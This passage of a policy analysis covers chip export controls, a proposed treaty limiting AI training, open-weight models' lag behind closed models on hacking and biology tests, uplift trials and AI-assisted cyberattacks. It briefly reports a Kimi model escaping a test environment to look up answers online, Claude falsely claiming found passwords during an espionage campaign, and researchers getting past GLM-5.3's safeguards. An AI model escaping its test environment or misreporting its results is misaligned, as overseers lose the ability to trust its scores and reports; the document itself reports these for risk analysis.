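Critics argue that the controls push China to build its own chip industry sooner. In September 2023 Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre chip from SMIC, although the controls aimed to hold Chinese factories to 14 or 16 nanometres. (Smaller numbers mean denser circuits.) By ChinaTalk's count, China now has about twice as much computing power from its own chips as from legal imports. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips already run popular models and are beginning to train new ones. Cunningham's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* reports that the delivery company Meituan claims to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips.

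Some of China's push for self-reliance would have happened without the controls. China was subsidising its chip industry years before 2022. When the US allowed H20 sales again in July 2025, China restricted imports of the chip, so it was pursuing self-reliance even when it could buy American chips. The shortage of memory and Moonshot's dependence on overseas data centres cast doubt on a Huawei executive's claim, quoted in Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*, that domestic chips had largely overcome the restrictions. The controls have probably brought Chinese chipmakers more customers and political support, but China still does not have enough chips.

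A chip shortage gives developers a stronger reason to find ways to train good models with less computing power. Chinese companies often publish their methods, which anyone with a modest cluster can then use. If the shortage speeds up this work, chip controls could slow China's largest projects and still make it cheaper for smaller groups to build capable models. Hugging Face connects the changing supply of chips with the interest in efficient open models, but American developers also want to save money, so the size of the effect is unknown.

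The other criticism is that controls harm negotiations. China has retaliated against them. The Asia Group's *Updated U.S. Export Controls on Advanced Chips Seek to Close Loopholes* (2024) reports that China responded to the December 2024 rules by restricting exports of critical minerals to American military users. In 2025, ten days after the affiliates rule took effect, China announced sweeping controls on rare earths, the metals used in magnets and electronics. Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion* reports that each side then suspended its new measure for a year under a truce in November.

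That episode supports both sides. The American rule provoked a damaging response, but it also gave Washington something to trade, and the two governments reached a deal within weeks. Talks on AI have also continued. A year after the first controls, Biden and Xi agreed to start them, and the remote-access rule took effect on the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

The United States presents its chip rules as a matter of national security, yet it suspended one in exchange for minerals and relaxed another to allow sales. This may do lasting damage to trust. Chinese officials could reasonably conclude that the aim is commercial advantage, which would give them good reason to distrust an American proposal to count and inspect China's chips.

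### What an agreed limit would need

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed proposal for replacing one-sided controls with a shared limit. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which believes that superintelligence would probably cause human extinction. Under the agreement, the United States and China would lead a coalition, and both would accept the same limits at home.

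The proposal measures training by the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those above 10^22. DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, so the ban would cover the kind of model companies were already releasing in early 2025. Any cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000, would have to move to a monitored site. The threshold in the American remote-access rule is nearly 50 times higher.

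Sixteen H100s running at half their maximum speed perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations per second. At that rate, they would need two years to reach the banned level but only about a week to reach the level that requires approval. Somebody with a small hidden cluster could therefore evade the approval requirement much more easily than the ban.

Scher and colleagues want to build up to the full agreement in stages. Several of its elements would be measurable before any limit on training took effect.

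| Possible first step | What outsiders could count | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Register existing chips | Share of all chips ever sold that appear in the register | Owners of smuggled chips have reason to hide them |
| Track new chips from the factory | Share of each month's output that reaches a declared site | Needs access to Chinese factories as well as TSMC |
| Station inspectors at large data centres | Number of sites with permanent access | Exposes commercial and military secrets |
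| Open a protected channel for whistleblowers | Laws on rewards, anonymity and asylum | Governments may treat the reports as spying |
| Set up a joint technical body | Staff, budget and date of the first review | Governments have to give it real authority |

Registration comes first because inspectors can't monitor chips they can't find. Finding smuggled chips would be hard, since Epoch's low and high estimates of smuggling differ by 1.3 million H100-equivalents. One percent of its central estimate would be 6,600 H100s, about three times the number of chips DeepSeek used for V3. An agreement would help because the Chinese government could search for chips that American investigators can't reach. But it would have to want to find them, and selling restricted American chips is not illegal in China today.

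Inspectors would also have to tell whether chips are training a new model or running an existing one, without seeing the owner's data. Scher and colleagues hope this can eventually be done with tamper-resistant mechanisms inside the chips. Until those exist, they propose giving inspectors continuous physical access to the chips, which neither American companies nor the Chinese army would readily accept.

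Algorithms would keep improving even if chips were counted, so models trained just below the limit would become more capable every year. The proposal therefore also restricts some research, and this is its weakest part. Scher lists 28 ways to verify such a restriction, from whistleblowers and search warrants to AI systems that review a company's code. But he cites a finding that developers had worked out around half of the algorithmic innovations in two leading models using fewer than eight H100-equivalents, and he knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. He hopes that making the research illegal would cut effort on it to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, but admits that this is speculative.

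Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the agreement would also forgo useful AI, give up the American lead and create some opportunities for authoritarian abuse. They say the political will for it does not exist. A government that thinks the danger of superintelligence is small or distant would find it absurd to accept these drawbacks. But the first two steps in the table don't depend on believing that the danger is large and near. A shared register of chips would also help a government that only wanted to know how much computing power its rival has.

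States would also want to be able to leave an agreement. Finke recommends limits for a fixed period, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing them, and a right to withdraw with four months' notice. No one has yet completed a leading data centre in less than four months, so the other members would have just enough time to respond if a country left to start building one.

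## Cyber and biological capabilities in widely available AI models

Once a developer publishes a model's parameters, chip controls do little to limit who can obtain it. The relevant indicator is then the download gap, the number of months an open-weight model takes to match the best closed model's score on a test of a dangerous capability.

### Calculating the gap for one model

On 14 August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai had trained the model specifically to find security flaws. The company withheld the parameters for two weeks of further testing because of how capable it considered the model. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, compare GLM-5.3 with closed models on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, which combines several tests into one score.

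| Model | Available | Parameters | Cyber score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | Closed | 157 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | Closed | 162 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | Closed | 165 |
| GLM-5.3 | End of August 2026 | Open | 160 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra | By October 2026 | Closed | 171 |

The closed models in this list first passed a score of 160 in April, and an open-weight model reached it at the end of August, so the download gap at that score was between four and five months. At 165, the gap was at least six months, because no open-weight model had reached that score by 23 October.

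Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, gives a longer figure for the same model because he counts from the closed models of March and April to October, when Epoch published the comparison. That figure measures how far behind open-weight models were in October, but the shorter one is right for measuring how long a hospital had to repair its systems before anyone could download GLM-5.3. Mantell and Stewart also warn that some of the scores are based on only a few tests.

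### The latest estimates

For general ability, Epoch AI averages the gap on its main index, while *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 tests. CAISI, the American government's testing centre, looked at both general and hacking ability in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026).

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has the longest official record of testing AI models' hacking abilities. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, reports tests of models on 70 short tasks and on simulated company networks. AISI repeated the exercise on harder networks for *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). There is little more on biology than a remark by the safety non-profit SaferAI, reported in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

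| Capability | Source | Open-weight model or period | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | Epoch AI | Average since January 2026 | 4 |
| General | CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 6 |
| General | *How far behind are open models?* | Public tests | 4 to 6 |
| General | *How far behind are open models?* | Private tests | 8 to 10 |
| Hacking | AISI | Most of 2025 | 6 to 10 |
| Hacking | AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, 2026 | 4 to 7 |
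| Hacking | CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 4 |
| Hacking | AISI | Kimi K3.1 Pro, November 2026 | About 5 |
| Biology | The Next Web, citing SaferAI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | "Only a few" |

The gap between open and closed models is wider on private tests than on public ones, probably because developers can tune a model towards questions they have seen. It also depends on task length. On AISI's short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched closed models four months older. On a simulated 32-step attack, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model almost seven months older.

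AISI thinks the gap in hacking ability between open-weight and closed models has broadly held since July, but closed models improved so much in the spring of 2026 that a model five months behind them is now much more dangerous. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, performed about as well on three new simulated networks as Anthropic's June 2026 model, Claude Mythos 5. Each successful attack cost about $42 to run, according to *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026).

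Closed models have meanwhile become more capable. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models, with their safeguards switched off, broke into AISI's hardest network in every completed run. By extrapolation, if open-weight models stay as far behind as they are now, one will do the same in the first half of 2027. However, AISI cautioned in July that past gaps don't show whether open-weight models will repeat the latest jumps.

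The single entry for biology is far too vague to support a trend. Safeguards are easier to compare, and CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than the American models it tested. Even a model that refused every such question would offer limited protection, because people who run it on their own machines can remove the refusals.

### Does a model help a novice in the laboratory?

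Models overtook specialists on written biology tests some time ago. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8 percent on a test of fixing virology procedures that have gone wrong, while expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1 percent on questions in their own specialties. In April 2026 SecureBio, which helped create the test, found that GPT-5.5 beat every expert score on SecureBio's written tests. The results were less conclusive on tasks the model had to carry out as an agent.

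Such scores don't measure uplift, because that requires comparing people who have the model with people who don't. OpenAI ran a trial in 2024 with 50 biologists and 50 students, and Anthropic ran a smaller one in 2025 for its Claude Opus 4 model. Two larger studies followed in 2026: Zhang and colleagues' *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, and Hong and colleagues' *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In all four studies, the comparison group could use the internet.

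| Study | Task | Result with the model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Answer questions about creating a biological threat | Accuracy up 0.88 points out of 10 for biologists and 0.25 for students, neither statistically significant |
| Anthropic | Write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon | Average score of 63%, against 25% without it |
| Zhang and colleagues | Solve biology problems on a computer | Novices 4.16 times as accurate |
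| Hong and colleagues | Carry out laboratory procedures by hand | 5.2% completed the core workflow, against 6.6% without it |

The first three trials tested what people could write, and models helped more as they improved. In the summer of 2025, Hong and colleagues tested what people could do by randomly assigning 153 novices to work with or without AI models on tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus. The percentages in the table correspond to four of 77 people with the models and five of 76 without, a difference of one person.

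The trial leaves open the possibility that models are useful in a laboratory. The group with models did better on four of the five individual tasks, and 69 percent of that group succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 percent of the other group. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that models multiplied the chance of success by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes both a mild hindrance and more than a doubling. The trial also used models from mid-2025, which several open-weight models have since surpassed.

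*AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, still describes physical laboratory work as a significant constraint, which is consistent with the trial. The larger gap in the evidence concerns trained people, on whom there is very little research because these studies mostly recruit novices. A competent microbiologist needs less help but is much closer to being dangerous, so even a small improvement could matter more.

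### Documented cyberattacks

There is stronger evidence of real use of AI for hacking than for biological attacks, because hacking isn't slowed by laboratory work. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that one criminal had used its Claude model to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them. That November it disclosed an espionage campaign against about 30 targets, which it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* recounts that the attackers had Claude carry out 80 to 90 percent of the operation. They broke into only a few of the targets, and Claude sometimes claimed to have found passwords that didn't work.

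Both cases involved a closed model, and the public knows about them because Anthropic could see what its customers were doing. It could also close their accounts. The developer of an open-weight model cannot see how a copy is used on somebody else's machine. Known attacks will therefore over-represent closed models, even if attackers prefer open-weight ones.

At least one early case involved an open-weight model. In July 2025, Ukraine's government computer emergency team described malware that queried an Alibaba model while it ran, and linked the malware to Russian military intelligence. The attackers used the model through a public hosting service, which made their choice of model easier to trace than if they had run a private copy.

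None of these cases shows that an unskilled group has done serious damage with a downloaded model. AISI's simulated networks don't show this either, because they have no defenders who notice and respond.

### Rules for a market in hacking tools

The main diplomatic effort on the spread of hacking capability is the Pall Mall Process, which Britain and France launched in London in February 2024. It deals with spyware and other intrusion tools that companies sell, mostly to governments. Israel, home of the company behind the Pegasus spyware, did not join the opening declaration. At a meeting in Paris in April 2025, more than twenty governments endorsed a voluntary code of practice for states. Among other things, it covers how governments should control exports, oversee their own use of these tools and respond to abuse.

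Going from a declaration to an agreed code in fourteen months is fast by diplomatic standards. But the agreement alone doesn't show that proliferation risk has fallen, and the code places no legal duty on its signatories. The code also assumes that models are sold and that someone can block a sale by refusing a licence. A company that releases a capable model for free has no customers to vet. The process could therefore succeed completely for models that are sold while the download gap stayed at five months.

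### The biological weapons talks

The Biological Weapons Convention still has no inspectors. In December 2022 its parties set up a working group to develop measures, including possible legally binding ones, on compliance, verification and other subjects. They asked it to finish by the end of 2025 if possible, and at the latest before the next review conference, due by the end of 2027.

The group came closest to agreement in December 2024. Its members had a package that would have created one body to review scientific advances and another to support cooperation, but they failed to reach consensus. The group then missed its preferred deadline of 2025 for agreeing on recommendations. In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention with an AI verification system. This was a notable change of tone, since the United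 States had rejected a verification protocol in 2001, but it was only a statement of intent.

This group is a borderline case under the test for a stall used for the autonomous weapons talks. It has produced drafts and its final deadline has not arrived, but its mandate is no stronger than in 2022 and the consensus rule still lets objectors block agreement.

International inspections under the treaty would help less with AI than one might hope. Inspectors would visit state laboratories and companies, whereas the new worry is a few people working with a downloaded model and rented equipment. The treaty obliges each party to prevent such work on its territory, but inspections are a poor way to find it.

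### Screening orders for DNA

A would-be attacker who follows a model's advice may still have to buy synthetic DNA. Suppliers can compare each order with the sequences of dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. Many large suppliers have done this voluntarily since 2009. Screening is a promising control because it works whichever model the customer used.

Governments have made uneven progress on screening. Under a 2024 US framework, federally funded buyers were to use suppliers that screen orders. An executive order in May 2025 called for a replacement within 90 days, but the deadline passed without one. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed screening duties in a draft law. Early in 2026, NTI identified what it considered the first serious bipartisan US bill to make screening mandatory. The recent movement is in national and European legislation, so a scorecard of treaties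 would miss it.

AI also makes DNA orders harder to screen. A team led by Microsoft reported in *Science* in October 2025 that protein-design software could alter known toxins enough for screening programs to miss many of them. After an update, the programs caught about 97 percent of the altered versions most likely to work. Controlling DNA has an advantage over controlling models because suppliers can apply improved screening to every later order, while developers can't change the copies of a model that people already have. But buyers can still avoid screening by ordering from a supplier that doesn't screen.

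### What Moonshot removed

Companies currently decide how capable an open-weight model will be, so any effect of diplomacy would be easiest to see in their decisions. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro is the clearest case because the company published a comparison of the model with and without its precautions.

Moonshot noticed that the model was getting better at exploiting software flaws as training went on. The company attributed this partly to security material in the general training data and security exercises in the later stage where the model practises tasks (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Moonshot removed both for the open release and kept the ordinary coding tasks. It then tested the resulting model on recently disclosed flaws in real software. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the scores.

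| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor from July 2026 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the removal, unreleased | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |

The removal reversed 9.5 points, or about a sixth, of the new model's 57.2-point gain over the old one. It had a smaller effect on what the public could obtain, because DeepSeek's model already scored 85.7 percent. Without the removal, the new model would have raised the best open-weight score in this list by 4.8 points.

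Moonshot's models have become much better at hacking since Kimi K3. *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by the British and American institutes AISI and CAISI, reports that K3 took full control of the target in none of 41 exploit tasks, while the most capable models did so in 20 on average. Three months later, Moonshot released a model that AISI ranks with Mythos 5 on its new test networks. AISI also found that the new model refused none of its hacking tasks.

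Outsiders can't check the 9.5-point reduction, because only Moonshot has the unreduced version, but its modest size is plausible. Finding a flaw in a program takes much the same skill as repairing one, so a company can't remove much of that skill without making its model worse at coding. The method may work better in biology, where more depends on specific knowledge. *Deep Ignorance*, a 2025 study by EleutherAI and AISI, filtered biological threat material out of a model's training data and found that the missing knowledge was hard to restore with further training. The model could still use such information if someone supplied it.

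### Why would a company do this?

The Seoul commitments, in which companies promised to set thresholds for severe risks, don't explain Moonshot's choice. Moonshot never signed them, and Z.ai, which did, behaved quite differently.

| Developer | Signed in Seoul | Decision in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Gave Mythos Preview only to selected defenders at first |
| Z.ai | Yes | Trained GLM-5.3 on hacking tasks, waited two weeks, then published it |
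| Moonshot | No | Removed hacking material, then published Kimi K3.1 Pro |
| DeepSeek | No | Published V4.1-Flash |

Z.ai released GLM-5.3 under a licence that allows almost any use (*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*). Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past its safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time (*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*). They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and gains if customers distrust open-weight rivals. However, CAISI also judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model at hacking. Four companies are too few to establish a pattern, but they show that a signature was neither necessary nor sufficient for restraint.

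Domestic law is a better candidate. In mid-October 2026 China proposed export controls that would ban exports of AI technology for generating malicious software and restrict AI tools for finding vulnerabilities, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). Moonshot announced its model about a week later, but it must have removed the training material well before the draft appeared. The published draft therefore can't have caused the decision, though the company may have known the rules were coming. If the final rules treat publishing a model's parameters as an export, they could limit open-weight hacking ability more than any existing international agreement. It isn't yet clear whether they will apply to a general coding model.

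Moonshot also had commercial reasons. The White House had accused it in July of using banned Nvidia chips, and in August K3 attracted scrutiny for escaping a test environment to look up answers online. A company that rents computing power abroad has good reason to avoid further trouble with the US government. The precaution also did little harm to the model's coding performance. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* gives the company's own figures, in which the released model scored 65.7 percent on a standard test of coding agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5.

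The remaining possible motive is conscience. Moonshot says it aims "not to release open weights that would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". It also argues that open models help defenders inspect neglected software and that capability should spread gradually. Moonshot voluntarily published the comparison showing how little the removal achieved, which is some evidence of sincerity. Commercial caution and real concern about misuse probably both played a part, but there is no public evidence to separate them. Moonshot's sincerity would be better tested if it had to give up coding performance or customers to keep its principle.

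Moonshot justified the release by saying that the model was still less capable than closed models that had been public for at least three months. A rule of this kind sets a minimum delay between the release of a closed model and the release of a downloadable model that matches it. Unlike the thresholds promised in Seoul, it does not limit how capable a downloadable model can be, so the permitted level rises every time an American company releases a better closed model.

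### One release and the value of delay

A common objection to partial agreements is that once one developer releases a capable model to the public without restrictions, the restraint of every other developer no longer matters for that level of capability. An article in Lawfare calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle". It recommends that governments prepare for a world in which everyone can run a model like Mythos 5 at home, and focus on stronger defences.

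The objection is right about what decides the date. Suppose five developers could publish an open-weight model with some dangerous ability 5, 6, 8, 11 and 14 months after the first closed one. (The numbers are invented.)

| Developers that agree to wait | First release | Delay gained |
|---|---|---|
| None | Month 5 | None |
| All except the one ready in month 6 | Month 6 | 1 month |
| Only the two fastest | Month 8 | 3 months |

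In this example, an agreement with four signatories delays the spread of these capabilities by one month, compared with three months for an agreement with two. The length of the delay depends on the fastest developer outside the agreement, so the number of signatories is a poor indicator of the delay.

An agreement that only delays a model's release can still succeed if someone uses the time. Fasano and colleagues report that Anthropic initially restricted Mythos Preview to trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software before comparable models spread. AISI also describes this gap as preparation time. The capability would have spread anyway, but fewer vulnerabilities remained when it did. How many fewer is uncertain, because flaws must be repaired after they are found and many organisations install repairs late.

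For cyberattacks, the reply is stronger than the objection. Defences take time to build, so the *Lawfare* argument for better defences also supports delay. But delay isn't enough on its own. In Saeri, Graham and colleagues' *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts put the chance of catastrophic harm from AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks within five years above 10 percent, even with practical precautions in place. These estimates are opinions collected in late 2025, and "catastrophic" included financial losses above $100 billion, which a very bad cyberattack could plausibly cause without killing anyone.

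Delaying a model's release by a few months helps much less in biology than in cybersecurity. Engineers can repair a program overnight, but new vaccines, better ventilation and disease monitoring take years. A longer delay would help more, and mandatory DNA screening is one of the few defences that governments could complete in that time. Early release is also riskier in biology, because a model published before those defences exist will still be available if laboratory work later becomes easier.
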